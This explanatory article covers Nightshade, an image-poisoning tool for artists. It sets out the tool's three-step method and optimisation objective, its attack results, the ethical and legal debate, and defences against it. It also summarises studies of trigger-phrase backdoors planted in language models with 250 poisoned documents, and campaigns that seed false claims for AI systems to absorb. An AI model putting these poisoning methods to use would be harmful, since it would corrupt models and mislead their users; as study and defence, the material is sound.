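# Nightshade and data poisoning as protest: the ethical and legal debate

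## What Nightshade does to an image and to a model

Nightshade is a free program that alters a picture so slightly that people barely notice, but enough to mislead an image generator that later trains on it. Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng, computer scientists at the University of Chicago, and their students described it in October 2023 and released it in January 2024. They made it for artists who object to companies training on their work without asking. It is a form of data poisoning, which means putting altered or misleading items into a model's training data so that the model behaves wrongly. Nightshade's makers present it as a way to make unlicensed copying expensive, while its critics call it sabotage.

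### Pictures, captions and opt-outs

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney learn from pictures paired with the text that accompanied them on web pages, often a caption or the "alt text" that describes an image for blind readers. Developers collect these pairs by scraping, which means automatically copying material from websites. During training, software adds random noise to a picture, and the model learns to remove it using the text as a guide. Over many millions of pairs, the model comes to link words with shapes, colours and textures. Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works* compares the result to a huge internal map on which related concepts lie close together.

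Many image generators, including Stable Diffusion, learn from features instead of raw pixels. A separate network, called a feature extractor, compresses each picture into these features, which are a much shorter list of numbers. Nightshade depends on the fact that two pictures can look nearly identical to a person but have quite different features.

Many artists found their own work in LAION-5B, a public collection of scraped image-caption pairs. The Chicago group, which publishes its tools as the Glaze Project, stresses that nobody had asked, credited or paid these artists. Some developers responded by offering opt-outs through a form, a list or a request to scrapers in a site's robots.txt file. Spawning, a company that runs such a list, reports in *We tested Glaze art cloaking* that 80 million images were opted out within a few months.

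Artists complained that opt-outs put the work on them. Tom's Hardware's *Nightshade Data Poisoning Tool Could Help Artists Fight AI*, drawing on MIT Technology Review, described the cumbersome steps that Stability AI and OpenAI required. Artists also complained that opt-outs leave the power with the companies, an objection that appears in the World Economic Forum's *What is Nightshade* (2023). VentureBeat's *Nightshade the free tool that poisons AI models is now available* quotes a statement in which the Chicago group calls opt-outs "unverifiable and unenforceable." Outsiders usually cannot inspect a training set, so they cannot tell who ignored a request.

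Nightshade does not need the developer's cooperation, but like the opt-out, it comes too late for pictures that scrapers have already copied. Shawn Shan, the doctoral student who led the work, confirmed this limit to the journalist Jon Keegan. Nightshade can affect a model only if someone posts an altered picture and a developer later scrapes it and trains on it.

### Turning "dog" into "cat"

A much cruder way to poison a generator is to post pictures of cats with the alt text "a picture of a dog". With enough of these, Shan told Keegan (2023) in *Meet Nightshade*, a model will start to associate the word "dog" with cats. But people can easily spot the mismatch, as can software that compares pictures with their captions, so a developer can throw such pairs out. Nightshade instead starts from a real photograph of a dog with a truthful caption and puts the mismatch into the image's features.

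Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, describe a procedure in three steps. Suppose the attacker wants the word "dog" to produce cats.

1. The attacker goes through a pool of ordinary captioned pictures and picks captions that centre on "dog". A caption that lists everything in a park, one dog included, would spread its influence over many words. "A dog on a lawn" concentrates it on one.
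2. The attacker asks an existing image generator for pictures of cats, using a plain prompt such as "a photo of a cat". These serve as reference images. Generated cats suit the purpose better than a mixed bag of photographs because they are typical and resemble one another, so the poisoned pictures all pull the model in roughly the same direction and do not cancel out.
3. The attacker takes the real dog photographs that belong to the chosen captions, pairs each with a reference cat, and searches for a small change to the photograph that brings its features close to the cat's.

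The search in the last step is an optimisation problem:

min over δ of D( F(x + δ), F(xₐ) ), subject to ‖δ‖ < p

Here x is the dog photograph, xₐ is the reference cat, and δ is the change to the photograph's pixels, so x + δ is the picture the artist will post. F is the feature extractor, and D measures the distance between two sets of features. The first part of the line therefore minimizes the distance between the altered dog's features and the cat's. The second part limits the size of the change, ‖δ‖, to a maximum p set by the attacker, using a measure designed to approximate how different two pictures look to people. This limit keeps the altered picture looking like a dog, since the search could otherwise redraw it as a cat.

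A developer who scrapes the altered picture ends up training a model on cat-like features paired with the word "dog". One such pair has very little effect, but many pairs with the same mismatch change the features the model associates with "dog".

The app hides most of this process from artists. According to the Glaze Project's *Nightshade Software User Guide*, it suggests a one-word tag for a picture's main subject, which the user confirms or corrects. The app then selects the false target. In the guide's example, it alters pictures of cars so that models mistake them for cows, and it should make the same substitution for every picture of a car. This consistency matters because users work independently, and if one artist's cars became cows and another's became teapots, their efforts would partly cancel out. The guide also advises placing the tag near the posted picture, as alt text or a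 caption, because the attack needs both the word and the image.

A higher "intensity" setting makes the poison stronger but more visible. The guide warns that on a computer without a suitable graphics card, a twenty-minute job can take five hours if other large programs are running. It also recommends against saying publicly that a picture is "Nightshaded", since developers could then filter it out.

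### Why a few hundred pictures can be enough

Before this work, researchers usually expected poisoning to require a large share of the training data, approaching 20% by the paper's account, which looked hopeless for a model trained on billions of pictures. Shan and colleagues argue that the attack depends on how many pictures teach the model a particular word, not on the total. That number is often small, a property they call concept sparsity. In LAION-Aesthetic, a public dataset of about 600 million image-caption pairs, only about 0.1% of captions mention "dog", even though it is a common word. Poison aimed at "dog" competes mainly with that 0.1%.

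The researchers tested Nightshade on four image generators of the time. They trained one from scratch on a million captioned pictures. The other three, Stable Diffusion 2, its larger successor SDXL, and DeepFloyd, were existing models that they trained further on a mix of clean and poisoned pictures. They attacked 121 concepts (91 everyday objects and 30 art styles) and used an automatic classifier and human raters to judge whether the attacks had worked.

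With 50 poisoned pictures per concept, the attack succeeded roughly 70 to 80% of the time. Fewer than 100 were enough to control what SDXL produced for a chosen prompt, and with 200 the success rate passed 84% across the models. Crude mislabelling was much less effective. On SDXL, its effect was apparent with 1,000 pictures but not with 500. The careful choice of captions, references and pixel changes therefore made the attack much stronger as well as harder to detect.

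These results from 2023-24 are impressive, but the figure of 100 pictures is easy to misread because its significance depends on the amount of clean data. The main text of the paper puts the clean data for each update at 100,000 pictures (the appendix says 50,000). A hundred poisoned pictures in 100,000 is 0.1%, about the share of captions that mention "dog" in LAION-Aesthetic. If dogs were about as common in the update, the model trained on roughly one poisoned dog picture for every clean one. In the full LAION-Aesthetic dataset, 0.1% is about 600,000 pictures, and a hundred poisoned ones would be a tiny fraction of those. Concept sparsity greatly reduces the number of poisoned pictures needed, but that number still depends on the model and the training run. Still, the three existing models had already learned about dogs from hundreds of millions of earlier pairs, and a short update was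 enough to overturn that.

### Spread and collapse

Poisoning one word also damaged the model's output for related words. Poisoning "dog" degraded "puppy" and "wolf", and poisoning "fantasy art" affected prompts for a dragon or for a castle from *The Lord of the Rings*. The researchers call this bleed-through. It weakens as the meaning of a word gets further from the target, and prompts for unrelated things came out more or less normally. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, attribute the effect to the structure that related concepts share inside the model, which would make it hard to change one concept without changing those close to it.

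Bleed-through makes blocking the one poisoned word a weak defense, because a user can still ask for a husky and get something feline. It also means that whoever chooses the tag does not fully control the damage.

In the most dramatic experiment, Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts in SDXL at once, using 100 images for each. The model could no longer produce meaningful images, even for prompts the attack had not targeted. It scored worse than a generator from 2017 on the paper's measures of image quality and of how well images matched their prompts.

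This result, which is behind the claim that Nightshade can "break" a model, took 25,000 poisoned pictures. If the clean data were the same 100,000 pictures as in the other tests, poison made up a fifth of the mix, in line with the old 20% expectation, and with 50,000 it would have been a third. Although a small number of pictures can spoil a single word, wrecking the whole generator this way took a large share of the data the model saw during the update. Whether artists posting pictures independently could ever reach such a share is a separate question. The paper also tested how well the poison survives a developer's attempts to filter it.

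### How Nightshade differs from Glaze

People often mention Nightshade together with Glaze, an earlier tool from the same laboratory, but the two are aimed at different people. Both make small, calculated changes to pixels that exploit the difference between what people see and what a feature extractor computes.

Glaze is designed to counter style mimicry, in which someone at home trains a free, downloadable image generator further on a small set of one artist's pictures so that it produces new work in that artist's style. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes "style cloaks" that interfere with this training. A cloaked charcoal portrait still looks like a charcoal portrait to people, but to a model it resembles, say, an abstract painting in the style of Jackson Pollock. A copyist who trains on cloaked images gets a poor imitation, but nobody else's model changes. The Glaze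 Project openly states that the tool also does little when the base model has already learned the style, as with Van Gogh or a popular kind of anime.

Nightshade changes the apparent subject of a picture but not its style. It targets the base model, the large general-purpose generator that a company trains on scraped data and that others use or build on. If the attack works, a prompt for "dog" produces the wrong images for every user of that model, including people who have never copied an artist. In InformationWeek's *A Lesson in Nightshade and Defenses Against GenAI Content Abuses*, Zhao similarly described Glaze as a small-scale defence for individuals and Nightshade as directed at those who train models on art from any source. The group calls Glaze defensive and Nightshade offensive.

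An artist who uses Glaze can hope to protect their own portfolio whatever other artists do, but an artist gains almost nothing from being the only one to use Nightshade, because the poison builds up only when enough shaded pictures of the same subject end up in the same training set. Nightshade also doesn't hide an artist's style, so its makers advise artists at risk of mimicry not to post pictures that are only shaded. They recommend running Nightshade first and Glaze second, although using both leaves more visible marks on the art.

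### Release and source code

Nightshade 1.0 came out on 18 January 2024 for Windows and newer Macs. Zhao told VentureBeat that people downloaded it 250,000 times within five days, straining the university's servers so much that the team had to add mirror sites. By then, Glaze had been downloaded 2.2 million times in less than a year. By mid-2025, the two tools together had been downloaded more than 8.8 million times, according to TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness*. Downloads indicate interest in the tools but don't measure how many poisoned pictures were posted online or ended up in a training set.

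When Nightshade was announced in 2023, Tom's Hardware reported that the team was preparing it as an open-source project, which would have let anyone read and adapt the code. After the release, Zhao told VentureBeat only that "we will likely do an open source version at some point". The Glaze Project's *Download Nightshade* (2024) offers only finished programs for Windows and Mac, the latest a bug fix from April 2024, and the licence forbids users to modify the code. The group deliberately kept Glaze closed-source to make attacks against it harder to design, and the same reasoning would fit Nightshade. In January 2024 the team also planned a tool combining Nightshade and Glaze, but it does not seem to have released one. In November 2026 the Glaze Project still listed Nightshade separately from Glaze 2.2.

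## The case for poisoning as resistance and the case against it

Zhao and Zheng began working on tools for artists after building Fawkes, which alters people's photographs to mislead facial recognition software. In a 2024 interview on the University of Chicago podcast Big Brains, they recalled that some artists wrote to ask whether Fawkes could do the same for art, then invited them to an online meeting about image generators. That meeting led to Glaze. Zhao said Nightshade followed because most artists would never hear of Glaze or lacked the computing power to run it, and because game studios, film studios and musicians had no protection at all.

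### Putting a price on scraping

Zhao's argument is mainly about power. MIT Technology Review's *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI*, published in October 2023, reports his hope that Nightshade would tip the balance back towards artists by strongly deterring AI companies from ignoring their copyright. On the podcast he called opt-out lists a "mirage of consent" and said that Nightshade gives copyright "a little bit of teeth". He also said that when an AI company negotiates with a small website, the site can either accept a nominal fee for its content or refuse, and then the company scrapes it anyway without paying. If scraped pictures might be poisoned, the company has to worry about finding clean data, which gives the site something to bargain with.

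Zheng calls the tool "collective copyright protection" because it works only if many people use it. She told Big Brains that its purpose is not to stop anyone from training a generative model, and that companies should ask for consent and buy the data. Finding and removing shaded pictures takes time and money, so ideally paying the artists becomes cheaper. "If you use the data ethically, your model is fine," she said. The team's release statement, quoted in *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024), made the same argument: the tool puts a small price on each picture used without authorisation, and its goal "is not to break models".

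Poisoning as resistance is a form of self-help, protecting one's rights directly instead of through a court. Axios' *"Poison pill" could sabotage AI trained with unlicensed images* (2023) similarly described Nightshade as a way to penalise developers without a lawsuit.

Whether licensing becomes cheaper depends on how the cost of cleaning grows. A company owes a licence fee for every picture it uses, but once it has built a reliable detector, it can check billions of pictures at little extra cost for each. If such a detector exists, filtering will probably cost less than licensing. Shan gave Keegan a slightly different answer from Zheng's. He said that when companies filter out shaded pictures, "in some sense, we also win", because they have removed data that artists didn't want them to use. Nightshade would then work like an opt-out that companies have a reason to respect, but the artists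 still wouldn't get paid.

The illustrator Eva Toorenent, quoted by the Communications of the ACM, compared opt-outs to a burglar's promise: "if you ask nicely, we won't break into your house". She told MIT Technology Review that Nightshade would make companies think twice, because taking art without consent could destroy their entire model. The artist Autumn Beverly had removed her work from the internet after finding it in the LAION database, and said that tools like Nightshade and Glaze had given her the confidence to post again. She said this three months before Nightshade was released, so any protection she already felt must have come from Glaze. Her relief is therefore weak evidence for Nightshade, which does little for a lone user.

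### Misuse by other people

Zhao admitted to MIT Technology Review that people might use the technique maliciously. The Nightshade paper suggests some commercial uses unrelated to struggling artists. Keegan asked Shan about two of them. A carmaker could poison the phrase "luxury cars" so that a generator draws Teslas, and Disney could make prompts for its characters produce generic substitutes. Shan compared the problem to digital rights management, the software locks on films and music, which protect copyright but, he said, have also often been misused. In 2023 Braden Hancock, head of technology at the AI company Snorkel AI, gave the much more dangerous example of poisoning the data that teaches self-driving cars to recognise stop signs and speed limits.

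Zhao replied that attackers would need thousands of poisoned samples to do real damage to the larger models, which train on billions of pictures. The same limit applies to protesters. Yet on the podcast, Zhao said that 100 or 200 shaded images of cows could be enough to teach a model that a cow has four wheels and a bumper. Both numbers can be right, since they may describe different models and amounts of clean data. But it is inconsistent to cite the small number as evidence that artists have leverage over a model and the large one as evidence that the same model is safe from attackers.

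A better reply is that the app picks the false target, so a carmaker couldn't use it to plant its own brand. The carmaker would have to build an attack from the published method. People with that skill had other ways to poison training data before Nightshade. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said in 2023 that hackers and criminals had been doing so for years.

The usual argument for publishing security research also applies here, that a weakness exists whether or not anyone describes it. Vitaly Shmatikov, a Cornell professor who studies the security of AI models, told MIT Technology Review that he knew of no robust defences against such attacks and that "the time to work on defenses is now". This supports publishing the paper, but it less clearly supports giving a finished tool to hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom want the attack to succeed.

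### Harm to people who never scraped anything

If Nightshade works, most of the people who see the wrong pictures will be the generator's users. Zheng's assurance that ethical developers have nothing to fear doesn't cover them. It may not fully cover ethical developers either, because one could license a collection without knowing that some contributors had shaded their pictures, or pick up a shaded picture that someone else had reposted under a free licence.

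Zhao, quoted in The Week, has compared Nightshade to putting hot sauce in your lunch so that nobody steals it from the office fridge. The comparison is imperfect because the hot sauce affects only the thief, whereas a company that trains an image generator on poisoned images can pass the effects on to its customers.

Shan told Keegan that there may be "some collateral damage", but he thinks it is worth it to give artists a way to fight back. Collateral damage normally means harm that an attacker could do without, whereas harm to users is part of how Nightshade deters companies. A company suffers because its customers ask for a cow and get a car, which, as Zhao observed on the podcast, is not what AI companies are trying to market. Nightshade's makers therefore have to defend making the product worse for its users to put pressure on the company, which is harder than defending an unwanted side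 effect.

Poisoning that harms a company's customers could still be justified. A rail strike also works through its effect on passengers, and many people think strikes can be justified. If poisoning deterred companies from taking artists' pictures, it would harm nobody, and a company that keeps taking them shares the blame for the harm. Ritu Jyoti, an analyst at the research firm IDC, argued in 2023 that artists may mask their own work as they like, and that a company that takes it without permission has only itself to blame. That seems right about the company, but it doesn't settle what the artist owes the customer, especially if the artist expected and wanted the customer to get bad pictures.

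The case against poisoning depends largely on how much harm it does. Someone who asks an image generator for a dog and gets a cat can see the mistake and try another generator. False text is more dangerous because readers may not notice it. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes groups that spread made-up claims for language models to pick up, and that once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Three Monash University academics argue in an essay for The Conversation, which Stuff republished in April 2026, that people trust AI systems too much, so poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist. This worry is much weaker for a cartoon dog, but it would apply to images if people relied on them to learn what a poisonous plant looks like.

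### Refusing to be scraped and trying to ruin a model

Hancock, who gave the stop-sign example, was comfortable with tools whose goal is "don't scrape me" but uncomfortable with "actively trying to ruin a model", a distinction many critics would accept.

Glaze is easily on the acceptable side of the line, since it only spoils attempts to copy one artist's style. Nightshade is harder to place. Its makers say they want licensing, and a company can avoid the damage by leaving unlicensed pictures alone. But Nightshade puts pressure on companies by damaging their models. Zhao told InformationWeek that once enough shaded samples add up, they start to "really disrupt" how models learn. Toorenent went further and spoke of destroying a model. The altered picture is the same whether the artist wants licensing or wants to destroy the model, so the line is more useful for judging motives than tools.

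A defender can reply that asking companies not to scrape had already failed. Companies could ignore a robots.txt file without penalty, and Nightshade is an attempt to impose one. This argument justifies some penalty for ignoring the request, but it doesn't establish how large the penalty should be, and no individual artist controls its size.

### OpenAI and "this type of abuse"

AI companies have rarely made the case against Nightshade themselves. Meta, Google, Stability AI and OpenAI did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked in 2023 how they might react to it. Zhao told Big Brains that companies would be legally shortsighted to lash out at his group in public. In private, he said, some current and former employees were "not terribly happy", but many others at large technology companies agreed with him.

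In November 2024, MIT Technology Review published an article by Melissa Heikkilä about Zhao's work. According to 80 Level's *OpenAI Describes Artists' Use of Glaze & Nightshade as "Abuse"*, the makers of DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion received requests for comment, but only OpenAI answered. Its spokesperson did not address data poisoning directly, but said OpenAI was still working to make its systems "more robust against this type of abuse."

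80 Level, a news site for game artists, took this to mean that OpenAI regards artists who use the tools as abusers. That may be right, but a company could use the same words about data poisoning in general, including attacks by criminals. 80 Level also took the remark as a sign that the tools work. That inference is weaker, because security teams defend against attacks that might work as well as attacks that already have.

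### The civil disobedience argument

The Monash academics suggest a more favourable label, civil disobedience, which is open, conscientious law-breaking meant to change a law or policy. They argue that data poisoning may qualify if AI companies, with the state's approval, are violating people's rights to privacy, copyright or secure work. They cite Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her seat and the bus boycott that followed, as well as the philosopher John Rawls, who thought civil disobedience could serve as a stabilising device in a constitutional system, "although by definition an illegal one".

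In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that civil disobedience must be public, nonviolent and conscientious, and that the person must accept the legal penalty. Openness and acceptance of the penalty matter because he saw civil disobedience as an appeal to the majority's sense of justice. People who break a law openly and accept the punishment show that they respect the law in general and sincerely believe that something in it is wrong.

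Many artists would pass the test of conscience, because although they want payment, they also appeal to a principle about consent that would protect other people. Publicity is a problem. The campaign is very public, since the researchers published their method and gave interviews, and Zhao testified before the Illinois legislature in November 2023. But the individual act is hidden, and the makers advise users not to label their shaded pictures. An artist could announce that some of the pictures on a website are shaded without revealing which ones, and deterrence needs something like this, since a company has to know about the poison to be deterred by it. But Rawls had in mind people who can be held to account for a particular act, and an unmarked picture makes that difficult.

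If altering one's own picture is legal, an artist who does it isn't breaking any law and doesn't need civil disobedience as an excuse. The Monash academics say the legal position of individual users is unclear and that they could face criminal penalties under American or British computer-misuse laws.

Rawls also expected people to try ordinary political means first. Digital Trends quoted the team calling Nightshade "a last defense for content creators against web scrapers", but it is more of a stopgap than a last resort, because other options were available. Artists were already suing AI companies in 2023. On the podcast, Zhao was pleased with the progress of new state laws, and Zheng said the tools give people time to work on law and policy.

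Nightshade fits Rawls's account of civil disobedience least well where he describes it as an appeal. Rawls thought that civil disobedience could warn and admonish but should not be a threat. Nightshade is supposed to change a company's behaviour by raising its costs, whether or not anyone there is persuaded.

None of this makes poisoning wrong, but it does mean that Nightshade's defenders can't simply claim the moral standing of civil rights protesters who openly defied segregated seating and waited to be arrested. Rawls had a separate name, conscientious evasion, for breaking an unjust law in secret, as people did when they hid fugitive slaves. Later philosophers, including Candice Delmas in *A Duty to Resist* (2018), have argued that covert or coercive resistance can also be justified.

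### Strikes, sabotage and obfuscation

Labour disputes are a closer comparison. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) describes a proposal by Nicholas Vincent, Hanlin Li and other researchers for using data as leverage. People can go on a data strike by withholding or deleting their data, or they can poison it by contributing meaningless or harmful data. Beverly was in effect on a data strike when she took her art offline, and she lost an audience as a result. Nightshade is meant to let artists keep their work in view while still putting pressure on the companies. But poisoning is less candid than openly withholding work, because the poisoner appears to go on supplying data as before.

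That makes poisoning look more like sabotage, and the Monash academics accept the comparison. Their examples include farm workers who broke machinery and hotel workers who put salt in the sugar bowls. The hotel example is apt because the sabotage affected the guests. In *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well*, Bailey cites the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century, and describes their actions as calculated, direct protest against systems that devalued skilled labour. One large difference in Nightshade's favour is that a shaded picture does nothing until a company takes it, whereas a Luddite had to break into the mill.

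A third comparison is with the privacy tactic of obfuscation, which Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum define in *Obfuscation* (2015) as deliberately adding ambiguous, confusing or misleading information to interfere with surveillance and data collection. They defend it as a tool for people who can't realistically refuse to be watched and can't see what happens to their data. Many artists are in a similar position. One example is AdNauseam, a browser extension Nissenbaum helped create, which clicks on every advertisement a person sees so that the clicks no longer reveal what that person likes.

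Similarly, Thomson, a scholar of visual communication, and co-authors compare data poisoning with make-up patterns that artists designed to defeat facial recognition. They see poisoning as a response to "an intrusion on the fundamental moral rights of artists and users". But the make-up hides only the person who wears it, so it resembles Glaze more than Nightshade. Nightshade also differs from obfuscation, which tends to bury a true signal in noise, because it repeats one false signal until a model learns it, and this affects everyone who uses the model. Of the three labels, sabotage fits the mechanism best, even if the motive is closer to that of a strike.

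### Poisoning AI as such

Unlike poisoning campaigns that seek licensing, Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, aims to damage AI itself. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes its website, which describes machine intelligence as "a threat to the human species" and says, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." An insider told The Register that the members work for major American AI companies, and argued that nobody can now stop the technology's advance and that "what's left is weapons".

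A company could satisfy Zheng by paying for the pictures it trains on, but Poison Fountain would still target a model trained entirely on licensed work. Its supporters therefore can't argue that poisoning hurts only those who take work without asking. They have to make the much larger claim that AI is so dangerous that damaging it is worth the harm to its users. Anyone who accepts that claim will find Nightshade timid, but it's possible to reject the claim, and Poison Fountain with it, without rejecting Nightshade.

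The public may not distinguish Nightshade from wider efforts to sabotage AI. By August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* was describing a growing online movement to make AI systems less useful, with "a huge risk of collateral damage". Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, grants that people can often manipulate AI systems. Earlier in the year, for example, Google's AI summaries were describing a cat called Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath who wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese. But he finds it hard to see such methods as resistance to the exploitation of creative work. A prank can embarrass a company without changing where it gets its data. Nightshade's makers at least explain how their tool would change that, but their explanation depends on the poison still affecting the models that companies actually build.

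## Which models it damages and whether it can be removed

Nightshade's supporters and critics both tend to assume that it works, and in published experiments it does. However, researchers ran those experiments on models they had trained or updated themselves, with far less data than a company would use to build a model.

### From 100 pictures to 12,000

The SDXL result of "under 100" poisoned pictures comes from an update with only 100,000 clean ones. Companies train their base models on far more, and LAION-Aesthetic alone has about 600,000 pictures of dogs. Shan's team put the poison needed at about 2% of a concept's clean pictures, which would be about 12,000 poisoned pictures for dogs in that dataset.

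Collapsing the whole generator would require far more shaded pictures, because it took a set in which they made up a fifth of the total. To reach that share alongside 600 million clean pictures, artists would have to get 150 million shaded ones into the set.

| Aim | Clean pictures | Poisoned pictures | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control one word | 100,000 | about 100 | measured on SDXL |
| Control one word | 600 million | about 12,000 | extrapolated from the 2% ratio |
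| Wreck the generator | 100,000 | 25,000 | measured on SDXL |
| Wreck the generator | 600 million | about 150 million | extrapolated from the one-fifth share |

Nobody has run the web-scale experiments, so the figure of 12,000 could be badly off. The SDXL update used about as many poisoned images of dogs as clean ones, which is fifty times the 2% ratio behind that figure. If a full training run needed the same balance, it would take 600,000 poisoned images. The gap may arise because the update had to undo what SDXL had already learned about dogs, which training from scratch doesn't require.

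The estimate of 12,000, though rough, helps to reconcile the makers' "under 100" with Zhao's remark that attackers would need thousands of samples to harm the largest models. Under 100 is consistent with a modest update, and thousands with a full training run. The estimate also suggests that the poison has the best chance of working during continued training, when a developer updates an existing model on new data, provided the update is small.

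Twelve thousand poisoned pictures of dogs is a plausible target, since it amounts to one successful picture for every 730 or so downloads of Glaze and Nightshade combined. Collapsing the whole generator would take about 17 pictures for every download. Brown Political Review's *Pick Your Poison* puts the number of images needed to disrupt a large model in the millions, which is probably too high for one word and too low for the whole generator.

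### When a few hundred are enough

The number of poisoned items may not have to grow with the dataset, because some other attacks need surprisingly few. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues calculated that an attacker could spend $1,000 on web domains that hosted some of the images in a public dataset of 400 million captioned images, then replace those images. They made the replacements only in their own copy of the dataset and used it to train a model that matches images with text. Poisoning 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. But changing how a model labels one image is much easier than changing what a generator draws whenever anyone asks for a dog.

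In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues published a larger study of language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which drew more attention. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. They added documents to the training text that each contained some ordinary prose, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with only 100 documents.

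Nightshade differs from the trigger-phrase attack on language models in three ways, so 250 shaded pictures might not be enough to spoil every image generator. A trigger phrase hardly ever appears in clean text, so the poison has little competition, while a shaded picture of a dog competes with hundreds of thousands of ordinary dog pictures. The language models also behaved normally unless someone typed the trigger, whereas Nightshade has to make a model fail for people who type everyday words. Finally, gibberish is gibberish to any language model, but Nightshade calculates its pixel changes against a particular feature extractor.

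The result for language models is also less settled than it appears from the headline number. In a related test, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a hidden behaviour of this kind. They did not test whether such behaviours persist through the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

The closest parallel for Nightshade would be a rare word, such as the name of a creature that one illustrator invented. With almost no clean pictures of the creature, a few hundred shaded ones might be enough to poison the word even in an enormous dataset, though nobody seems to have tested this. But a company loses little if its model can't draw something that few customers ask for, and the words that would hurt it most are generally the hardest to poison.

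### Deployed models

There seems to be no public record of Nightshade damaging an image generator that a company had released. Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, told Tech Monitor in late 2023 that data poisoning was still an academic exercise and that nobody knew how well it would work against a model as large as Midjourney. No published test appears to have resolved this since.

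This silence is hard to interpret, because a company that found Nightshade-treated pictures in its data, or discarded a damaged model before release, would have little reason to announce it. But users would have noticed if a popular generator had started drawing handbags when asked for cows, so Nightshade has probably not corrupted how any major product responds to a common word. It may still have taken up some companies' time.

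Shan, Zheng and Zhao of the Chicago group co-wrote a 2025 paper on a different attack that gives a technical reason to doubt Nightshade. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) explains that poison of Nightshade's type depends on knowing the feature space of the model that will train on it, and that poison made for one model is "likely to have low impact on other models". Nightshade did carry over between several generators in the original tests, but an artist who shades a picture today can't know which feature extractor a company will use in two years. This is a significant concession because the case for Nightshade as a deterrent is about future models.

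### Open models

The three existing models that Shan's team poisoned are all open models, whose trained weights anyone can download, run and train further. Wu and colleagues also poisoned only open models. The evidence of damage therefore comes entirely from the kind of model that hobbyists and academics use. This doesn't show that closed models are safe, because outsiders can't retrain them from their weights to test them.

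One argument against Nightshade is that, in practice, it would harm open projects most. Their feature extractors are public, so a toolmaker can compute poison directly against them. Many people who adapt open models train on only a few thousand pictures, so a hundred poisoned ones could be a large share. A small team may have nobody to check the data. If a widely used open model were poisoned, everyone who built on it would inherit the fault. Barber's *The Technical and Ethical Implications of Protecting Datasets from Generative AI Training* makes the narrower point that developers further down the line may not know that anyone altered the data.

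The argument is plausible but untested, and openness also offers some protection. People who have already downloaded a working model can keep using it even if the next version is damaged, and outsiders can compare the two to look for the fault. A newer open model with a different feature extractor may also be unaffected by poison that Nightshade calculated for an older one.

Artists can fairly reply that developers of open models scraped their work too. Wu and colleagues checked the documentation for 13 well-known generators. Ten had usable information about their training data or captions, and the developers of nine of those said they had used images from the internet. Most of the ten were open. An artist who objects to copying without consent has no obvious reason to exempt a developer who gives the resulting model away, especially since people who imitate a particular artist's style often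 use a free model. This answers the complaint that Nightshade hits the wrong target, but cleaning the data still costs small developers more relative to their means.

### Filters and machine-written captions

Shan told Keegan, writing for The Markup, that his team had designed the poison to be "very hard to separate" from good data. The team's original experiments tested several defences, including filters that discard pictures with unusually high training error or captions that seem not to match. These defences worked poorly against Nightshade, because a shaded picture of a dog with a truthful caption has little that these filters can detect.

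Since then, developers have changed how they caption pictures. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, every generator from DALL-E 3 onwards with documented captions relies on a vision-language model, which is software that writes descriptions of pictures. This defeats crude mislabelling, because the software replaces the false caption "dog" on a picture of a cat with "cat". It doesn't defeat Nightshade, because the software correctly captions a shaded picture of a dog as "dog", and the hidden cat features still reach the generator. Long machine-written captions might weaken the poison, though, since Nightshade works best when a caption centres on a single subject.

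The Chicago researchers then attacked the captioning software. For example, they altered pictures of statues so that the software described them as cats, and a generator trained on the mislabeled pictures drew statues when asked for cats. With 125 such pictures for each of 25 concepts, the attack succeeded 94 to 99% of the time on three open generators. The poison was again a large share of the data, a quarter of the 12,500 pictures in each update. When the team trained an older model from scratch on about 500,000 pictures, 2.5% of them poisoned, the attack succeeded 97% of the time.

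They went on to test defences against their own attack, and the contest went back and forth:

- Compressing pictures as JPEGs before captioning them stopped the false captions completely. After the researchers redesigned the attack to survive compression, 89% of the altered pictures fooled the captioner again.
- Software that scores how well a picture matches its caption caught all the poison at first, but only 6% after the redesign.
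- A heavier method called DiffPure, which uses an image generator to redraw each picture without the hidden changes, cut the rate of false captions to 1.7% even against the redesigned attack. It also blurred the pictures enough that the developer would have to discard over a quarter of the dataset.

DiffPure took more than 26 days to process 50,000 pictures on one graphics card. At that speed, 600 million pictures would take a single card about 850 years. A large company could spread the work among thousands of much faster cards, but a hobbyist could not. Wu and colleagues conclude that such a "cat-and-mouse game" would raise the cost of training on scraped pictures, which is what Nightshade's makers want. But these results concern a different attack, which the group does not seem to have built into Nightshade.

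### LightShed

In 2023, Tramèr expected that better filters and new model designs would probably make Nightshade's poison harmless. Shmatikov warned the same year that he knew of no robust defences, but he was describing the field at the time, so the two views were compatible. For Nightshade in particular, Tramèr's forecast now looks right.

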